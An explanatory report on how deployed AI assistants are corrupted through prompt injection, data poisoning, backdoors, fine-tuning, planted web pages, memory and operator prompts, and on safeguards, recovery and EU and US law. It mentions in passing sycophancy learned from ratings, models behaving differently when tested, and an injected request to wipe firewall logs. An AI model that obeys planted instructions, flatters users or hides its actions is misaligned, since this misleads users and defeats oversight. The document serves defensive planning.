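|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning (F) | Give ratings little weight (deployment) | Watch for trends in behaviour (deployment) | Release each version to a few users first (argued) | Return to an earlier checkpoint (deployment) |
| Hostile prompt (x) | Safety training and classifiers (experiments) | Look for repeated attempts in the logs (argued) | Limit the length of conversations (deployment) | Start a new conversation (deployment) |
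| Prompt injection (r) | Train the model to rank instructions (experiments) | Probes and classifiers (experiments) | Limit the agent's actions (experiments) | Remove the text, restart and change any exposed passwords (argued) |
| Third-party fine-tuning (θ) | Screen the data and stop training early (experiments) | Test with innocent questions as well as harmful ones (experiments) | Withhold or switch off the altered copy (argued) | Return to the original weights (experiments) |
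| Data poisoning (D) | Integrity checks and filters (experiments) | Scan the model for backdoors (experiments) | Limit the agent's actions (argued) | Retrain without the planted material (experiments) |
| Retrieval contamination (r) | Ignore sites that anyone can edit (experiments) | Look for signs that several pages share an author (argued) | Send high-stakes questions to a person (argued) | Block the page (experiments) |
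| Memory (m) | Save nothing from outside documents (argued) | Show users their saved notes (argued) | Ask the user before acting on an outside note (experiments) | Delete every note from the bad source (experiments) |
| Operator instructions (s) | Require a second person to approve changes (argued) | Compare the live prompt with the approved copy (argued) | Pause the service (deployment) | Restore the earlier prompt (deployment) |

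Only seven of the 32 entries have evidence from real use, and only one of those is a way to prevent corruption. Companies use classifiers and safety training in live products, but most of the results they publish come from tests.

Memory and the operator's instructions are the only routes in the table where both prevention and detection are supported only by argument. The lack of evidence matters more for the instructions, because a changed prompt can reach every user within minutes. Chu proposes an inventory of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including a fingerprint of the system prompt. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone edits a single word. If xAI had compared such a code with the approved one each time its software loaded a prompt, it could have noticed within minutes that Grok was using old instructions in July 2025. Nobody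 has yet built the full inventory.

The labels show what kind of evidence exists, not how well a measure works. Vassilev and colleagues warn that studies of defences rarely use the same assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. Results may also not carry over from one model to another. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

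The evidence was weakest for slow attacks. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chu reviewed in April 2026 tested an attack that begins in one session and takes effect in another. MemSecBench has since begun to fill that gap.

### When a remedy misses the route

Suppose a bank's assistant gives customers a phone number that belongs to a fraudster. If the assistant found the number on a planted web page, the bank needs to block that page. Retraining the model would be expensive and would not help, because the assistant would look up the same page again.

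If the model learned the number in training, blocking the page wouldn't change the weights, and the assistant could still give the number even with search switched off. If someone had put the number in the system prompt, the developer could screen every document in the training data without finding it.

A filter for abusive language would pass the false phone number in all of these cases, because it looks just like a real one. Such a filter might have stopped many of Tay's worst posts, which were openly hateful. A better safeguard here would be ordinary software that compares every phone number in an answer with the bank's own list before the customer sees it. This check works whichever route the number took, but only for facts that the bank can list, so it wouldn't catch a false statement about how to reverse a payment.

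A fix aimed at the wrong route can also appear to work. If the planted page drops out of the search results during the six weeks it takes to retrain the model, the bank would credit the retraining and remain vulnerable to the next planted page. To check, the bank could give the old page to a test copy of the new model and see whether the false number reappears.

### Measures that help against several routes

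An operator can't know which route the next problem will take, so measures that cover several routes are a sensible place to start. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends many such measures.

In a staged release, the operator starts a new system with few users or few powers and gradually adds more. This limits the damage from a bad update whether the fault lies in the weights, the prompt or the software. It works poorly for rare faults. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial with 5,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including it. A staged release also can't reveal a web page that somebody plants after the trial.

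Regression tests are fixed sets of questions that the operator repeats after every change to see whether any answers have become worse. Abbas and colleagues recommend them for systems whose models and memories keep changing. The operator should also run them on a schedule, because a new web page can change the answers even when the system hasn't been updated. The operator should test the exact version that customers get. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantisation, a common way of compressing weights to save memory. Regression tests cover only the questions somebody thought to include, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

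Logs help investigators with every route, provided they record what the model read as well as what it wrote. But they are often incomplete. Chu cites a study in which every agent framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct why an agent had acted. Logs can also be misleading. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical attacker who works through a trusted purchasing agent, so the records look legitimate. In another example, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agencies therefore recommend that agents be unable to change logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

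Limits on what an agent may do can reduce the harm from an injected instruction, a backdoor or bad information in its memory. To judge the risk, David C suggests imagining that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If that would be intolerable, the agent has too much power. But these limits don't protect against harmful advice, because a person can act on a wrong answer even when the assistant has no tools.

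Finally, operators need a way to switch off or restore the system. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to keep an emergency shutdown for agents. Separate switches are better, because they let an operator turn off web search alone and keep the rest of the service running. Operators also need a clean copy to restore. If an operator backs up an assistant's memory every night and discovers a planted note after three weeks, the last 20 backups may contain the note too.

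### How long recovery takes

The times below are rough. The time for checkpoints comes from OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, and the shortest time for retraining comes from a small experiment.

| Action | Typical time | What the operator or user loses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | Seconds | The conversation | Anything the assistant has already sent or saved |
| Clear the memory | Minutes | Good notes as well as bad ones | The document or conversation that the bad note came from |
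| Block a web page | Minutes | Any true information on the page | Copies on other sites |
| Restore a prompt | Minutes to hours | Useful changes since the old version | Faults in the weights |
| Return to a checkpoint | About a day | Improvements since the checkpoint | The bad data, which could corrupt the next version |
| Retrain | Minutes for a small model, possibly months for a large one | Computing power and staff time | Web pages, saved notes and prompts |

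Repair time is only part of the delay. If a fault produces bad answers at a steady rate, the total is roughly

bad answers = answers per hour × (hours to detect + hours to repair)

Suppose a planted page causes two bad answers an hour, the operator notices after 30 days, and blocking the page takes an hour. That makes 1,442 bad answers. Blocking the page ten times faster would prevent fewer than two of them, but noticing the problem after one day would prevent 1,392. When a route is quick to repair, spending money on detection therefore usually helps more than spending it on repair. Spending on repair can help more when training data is poisoned. If retraining takes two months, the operator needs a safe substitute in the meantime, such as an older model.

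Researchers are trying to avoid full retraining through unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights to remove the influence of particular training examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) compared the two on poisoned models that summarise text. Retraining without the poisoned examples took 18 minutes each time and reversed all of the damage. Unlearning took much less time and reversed nearly 85%. Saving time would matter far more for large models, but there is less evidence that unlearning works on them. *Position* (2026), a critique of unlearning research, cites a 2025 study of several attacks and model types in which existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour that poisoned data had caused. If even a small part of a backdoor remains, an attacker could still be able to use it. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable stopgap, but not yet a substitute for weights trained without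 the poisoned data.

### What security agencies say about the limits

Vassilev and colleagues list theoretical reasons to doubt that prevention will ever be complete. One result they cite shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring that behaviour out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer doesn't rule it out. Another shows that a filter based on a model can't block every forbidden output. A third describes backdoors that are mathematically undetectable, although nobody knows whether they are practical in large models. Safeguards are still useful, because most people who would try an attack that takes a minute won't try one that takes a month of work.

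Stronger protection also usually makes a system less useful. Vassilev and colleagues say there is generally no mathematically best balance between accuracy and resistance to attack. An operator can rule out an option if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. To choose among the remaining options, it has to decide which measure it values more.

To make that choice, an operator needs to know how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests. Chu found that most published evaluations leave this out. In Chu's example, a defence stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of normal behaviour. If an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and ten are attacks, that defence would stop nine or ten attacks and interrupt almost 4,000 legitimate requests. Strict limits on actions also make agents less useful. The Record, a cyber security news site, reports that the person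 who proposed one fix for prompt injection admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

ASD's ACSC and partner government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature. The NCSC, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, says an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many agents already in use.

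More detailed American guidance is unfinished. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) plans separate lists of security controls for generative AI, agents and AI developers, which NIST intends to finalise in 2027. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommended keeping clean recovery copies, being able to shut systems down fast, and checking that containment works before an agent resumes. ("Super intelligence" is now US agencies' term for AI, under an executive order of September 2026.) These practices would help against several routes, but the document covers incidents in which agents exceed their instructions on their own, and excludes those caused primarily by prompt injection or deliberate backdoors.

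### A worked example: a pharmacy's assistant

A hypothetical chain of 40 pharmacies has an assistant in its app. The assistant runs on a model that the chain fine-tuned on past customer enquiries. It searches the web, saves notes about each customer, and learns every month from their ratings. It has about 2,000 conversations a day and can't dispense medicines. The chain has 60 days of staff time to set up safeguards.

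It could rank its exposures by how serious the harm would be, how many customers it could affect, and how easily someone could cause it.

| Rank | Exposure | Worst likely result | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search | A customer takes a dangerous dose that a planted page recommends | Anyone can publish a page, and it can reach every customer who asks |
| 2 | Memory | The assistant relies on a false note about an allergy | The harm is as serious but usually affects one customer |
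| 3 | Fine-tuning | The model gives reckless advice on many subjects | It reaches everyone, but the chain can test the model before release |
| 4 | Ratings | The assistant learns to tell customers what they want to hear | The change is gradual, and the chain can stop it at any time |
| 5 | System prompt | A careless edit removes a safety rule | Few people can edit the prompt, and restoring it is quick |
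| 6 | Hostile prompts | The assistant insults a customer who provoked it | The effect lasts for one conversation |
| 7 | Poisoned pre-training data | A hidden trigger produces dangerous advice | Nobody has publicly shown a case in a deployed model, and the chain can do little about it |

To choose between safeguards, the chain could use a formula from Abbas and colleagues:

net value = U − λ(C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σ pₖLₖ)

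U is the value of the correct answers. The three C terms are the costs of running the model, repeating failed attempts and having people check the results. For each type of failure k, pₖ is its probability and Lₖ is the loss it causes. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as U, and equals 1 if both are in money. The sum excludes severe harms because they can be ranked by severity but not priced, and adding a severity score to a cost in money would give a meaningless total. Instead, each severe harm has a maximum probability, and the operator rejects any system that exceeds it, however valuable the system is.

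Suppose each correct answer about a product saves the chain £1, and each request costs £0.05 to process. If the assistant can search the whole web, it answers 95% of questions correctly, for a net value of £0.90 per question. If it can search only a short list of approved medicines sites, it answers 80% correctly, for a net value of £0.75. The chain should still choose the approved sites, because it has set a limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000. Its pharmacists estimate three in 100,000 with the whole web and one in 200,000 with the approved sites.

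These estimates are guesses, and the chain could hardly test them. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, it would need about 300,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, which would take 150 days. This is a good reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on a precise error rate. For example, strangers normally can't publish on an approved site, however often the assistant makes mistakes.

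The chain could spend its 60 days as follows. The costs are invented.

| Safeguard | Days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search only approved sites | 10 | Yes |
| Send questions about doses, drug interactions and symptoms to a pharmacist | 12 | Yes |
| Read allergies and prescriptions from the pharmacy's records, and save only preferences in memory | 8 | Yes |
| Stop training on ratings | 1 | Yes |
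| Write 300 test questions and run them nightly and after every change | 20 | Yes |
| Keep dated copies of the prompt and model, with separate switches for search and memory | 7 | Yes |
| Add a filter for abusive language | 10 | Later |
| Scan the model for backdoors | 25 | No |

The chosen measures take 58 days. Limiting the assistant to approved sites reduces the risk from both false claims and injected instructions, so this measure deals with the most serious exposure first. Keeping medical facts out of the assistant's memory prevents a planted note from replacing a patient's record. The test questions help detect corruption through fine-tuning, the prompt and the search results. They should include everyday questions as well as dangerous ones, since a badly fine-tuned model may still refuse harmful requests. Stopping the training on ratings takes a day and removes that route. The chain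 can still use low ratings to choose conversations for a pharmacist to read.

The backdoor scan is worth little here because current scanners miss many kinds of trigger, and sending risky questions to a pharmacist already limits the harm from a backdoor. The filter for abusive answers can wait because such an answer would be embarrassing but is unlikely to injure anyone.

The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful. If 400 questions a day go to pharmacists and each takes three minutes, that is 20 hours of work a day across the chain, or half an hour per branch. The assistant also can't answer questions about a new supplement that no approved site mentions. These losses are acceptable for a pharmacy but might not be for a garden furniture shop.

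The plan still leaves gaps. Someone could hack an approved site, or the assistant could fail to recognise a question about a dose and answer it itself. The ranking would also change if the chain gave the assistant more power. If the assistant could order repeat prescriptions, a hostile prompt could do much more than produce an insult, so the chain would need to rank that risk near the top.

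## Who can apply each safeguard, and what does the law require of them?

The pharmacy chain could apply many safeguards itself because it had fine-tuned the model and ran the assistant. But it couldn't inspect the model's pre-training data or take a false page off the web. No single company controls everything that shapes an AI system's answers, and the people harmed by a corrupted system often control none of it. The EU's AI Act gives some of the companies involved legal duties, but its most relevant rules cover only certain sensitive uses of AI and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

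### Who controls which part

The developer controls the original training data and weights, so only the developer can filter that data or retrain the model from the start. Whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the examples used for fine-tuning. The operator writes the system prompt, decides what the assistant may save in memory, and chooses which sources it may search. Website owners decide what stays on their pages, and search engine companies decide whether an assistant can find those pages.

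One company can have several of these roles. xAI trained Grok, wrote its prompt and owned the social network where it posted, so xAI could apply safeguards against almost every route. A travel insurer that rents both its model and its search service controls little more than the prompt and the memory.

The people and companies harmed by a corrupted AI system often cannot fix it. When an assistant finds a fraudster's number on a planted page and presents it as a bank's helpline, the caller loses money and the bank loses trust. If another company runs the assistant, neither the caller nor the bank can change its answers or the search index. The assistant's operator and the search company can, but they lose little by acting slowly.

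CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In the example, a hospital uses AI systems from four suppliers. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The supplier of the risk-rating system improves it by recalibrating it on data from newer patients. The alarm system may then work less well, even though its own supplier has changed nothing.

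Contracts can close some of these gaps. For example, an operator's contract could require the developer to report any poisoned checkpoint. But someone who calls a fraudster's number usually has no contract with the website or search engine that made the number easy to find.

### Is an ordinary chatbot "high-risk"?

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain would be the provider of its assistant even though another firm built the model.

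The strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. General conversation is not on the list, so Tay, SimSimi and Grok would almost certainly have fallen outside these rules.

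Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on a system's purpose, so they can cover an attack on one system but not the same attack on another. In the earlier example, a CV hides an instruction to approve the candidate. If the recruiter uses a tool built to rank applicants, that tool is high-risk, and its provider will have to protect it against such attacks. If the recruiter gives the CV to a general office assistant and asks it to compare the candidates, the harm to the other applicants is the same, but CERRE finds it less clear whether the high-risk rules apply.

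### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. It explicitly covers some of the routes to corruption.

Providers of systems that keep learning must remove or minimise the risk of feedback loops, in which biased answers influence the system's later input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one reason the data a model receives in use can drift from its training data. The rule fits GPT-4o's flattery, which users' votes probably made worse. It fits trolling less well, because the bad material comes from the trolls rather than the model.

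Providers must also, "where appropriate", take measures against attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Model poisoning manipulates a ready-made component used in training, such as a downloaded model. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err. Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for such attacks, so technical standards will largely determine which measures are sufficient.

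Any coverage of the other routes comes from the law's broader wording. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, including those caused by interactions with people or other systems.

| Route | Coverage in Article 15 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Explicit (feedback loops) | Hostile votes may fit data poisoning better |
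| Data poisoning | Explicit | How much checking is enough |
| Hostile prompts | Probably covered as inputs designed to cause a mistake | Whether obeying a forbidden request is a "mistake" |
| Prompt injection | Probably covered by the same words | Whether text inside a web page is an "input" |
| Third-party fine-tuning | Explicit only if someone has tampered with a component | A customer who retrains its own copy is not attacking it |
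| Retrieval contamination | General duty of resilience | The model may have read the false page correctly |
| Memory | General duty of resilience | Whether a false note is a "fault" |
| Operator instructions | General duty to perform consistently | The security rules concern "unauthorised third parties", not the operator |

The doubts in the last column are about how to interpret Article 15, and courts haven't had a chance to settle them because the article doesn't apply yet. A court could plausibly treat a planted page as a fault in the system's environment. It would find it harder to apply the security rules to a prompt that the operator wrote itself, such as xAI's "politically incorrect" line for Grok.

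### When a modifier takes over the provider's duties

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In an example from CERRE, a firm that connects to a general chatbot and uses a prompt template to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

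A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. Changes from online learning don't count if the provider planned and documented them in advance. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

That exception is sensible, since a company that updates its model every five hours can't repeat a full assessment each time. But many small updates can add up to a large change, as could have happened when Cursor's model began editing less. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, could consider periodic checks for this, though they would add to companies' costs.

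When a new provider takes over an AI system, the first provider must help it. Under an amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this help includes technical documents, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no apparent duty on the modifier to tell the first provider about the change, so a developer may never learn that a customer's altered copy exists.

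### The compute threshold for fine-tuned models

Different rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind most chatbots. The Act itself does not settle who is responsible after somebody fine-tunes one, as the law firm Orrick points out in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission has filled the gap with guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider only if

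compute used for the modification / compute used to train the original model > 1/3

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose a systemic risk.

An example shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below this. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of insecure code with 500 tokens each. The ratio is

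(6,000 × 500) / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000002

The threshold is about 1.7 million times larger than that, yet 6,000 such examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The threshold measures how much work the modifier did, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed.

The underlying legal test is broader. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assesses case by case. Fine-tuning on a small dataset might meet that test if it stripped the safeguards from a very powerful model. But the Commission says most fine-tuning will not create new duties, and it expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

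The gap may matter less than it seems, because even above the threshold the Commission requires modifiers to document only their changes and the new training data. These records would help investigators find a cause, but they wouldn't stop bad behavior learned in one narrow area from spreading to others. The Commission also has a fair reason for the high threshold, since thousands of small firms fine-tune models harmlessly.

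### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Rejections by a hiring tool that learned to screen out applicants because of their ethnicity would probably qualify, while an insult or a false product recommendation rarely would.

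The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines. A provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, corruption could go unreported for as long as it stays hidden.

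Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Clearing the memory or restoring an old prompt to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule. Investigators can avoid the problem by running such tests on a copy of the system, which is good practice anyway.

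Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also test their models against attacks and protect the models and their infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The reporting duty can apply to the model behind an ordinary chatbot, but its scope is uncertain because, as *AI Act incident notification* points out, the Act defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI system, while this duty concerns models. The duty also binds only the model's developer, so an operator that rents the model and discovers a tampered system prompt has no matching duty to report it.

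### What applies in December 2026

The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls this delay the amendment's most consequential change.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security (Article 15) and takeover of duties (Article 25) | Providers and modifiers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
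| Incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect yet |
| Incident reports, attack tests and security for models | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
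| Safeguards against sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Providers of any AI system that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |

Article 73 is in force because the amendment did not postpone its chapter, but the amendment did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The European Union also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Together, these provisions seem to mean that Article 73 binds almost nobody before December 2027. The exemption could last much longer for some products. If a hiring tool launched in 2027 later picks up a bias from its users' ratings, its provider could argue that the design has not changed and the tool is still exempt.

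The rule on sexual images comes closest to a general duty to resist hostile prompts, although it covers only this material. A provider may not market a system that can foreseeably produce such images unless it has reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. The provider must also correct misuse that people report. The rule covers output that users can get without "significant technical modification" of the system, but it doesn't settle whether a cheap fine-tuning run counts as significant.

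For planted web pages, the closest existing duty comes from another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create. The amendment makes those assessments the starting point for examining an AI system built into one of these search engines, such as one that writes summaries above the results. It doesn't require owners of small websites to check whether their pages mislead chatbots.

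The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, under the AI Act, of most systems whose provider also built the model, and of systems built into very large platforms. The office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep its data. An investigator with these powers might have established what Tay learned, or which instructions caused Grok's posts. But the office can use them only to enforce the Act, and a chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood without anyone breaching the duties in the table.

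### Consumer protection in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without deciding whether a system is high-risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company advertised its assistant as reliable while knowing that it gave out a fraudster's phone number, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers. How the number got into the system would matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew and could have prevented.

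The FTC can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled its customers, and made the company delete face-recognition models developed with their photos. That case was about consent rather than corruption, but a similar order could force a company to withdraw a model trained on data it should not have used. Section 5 of the FTC Act sets no technical requirements in advance, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Section 5 is therefore better suited to punishing a company that ignored a known fault than to making companies look for unknown ones.
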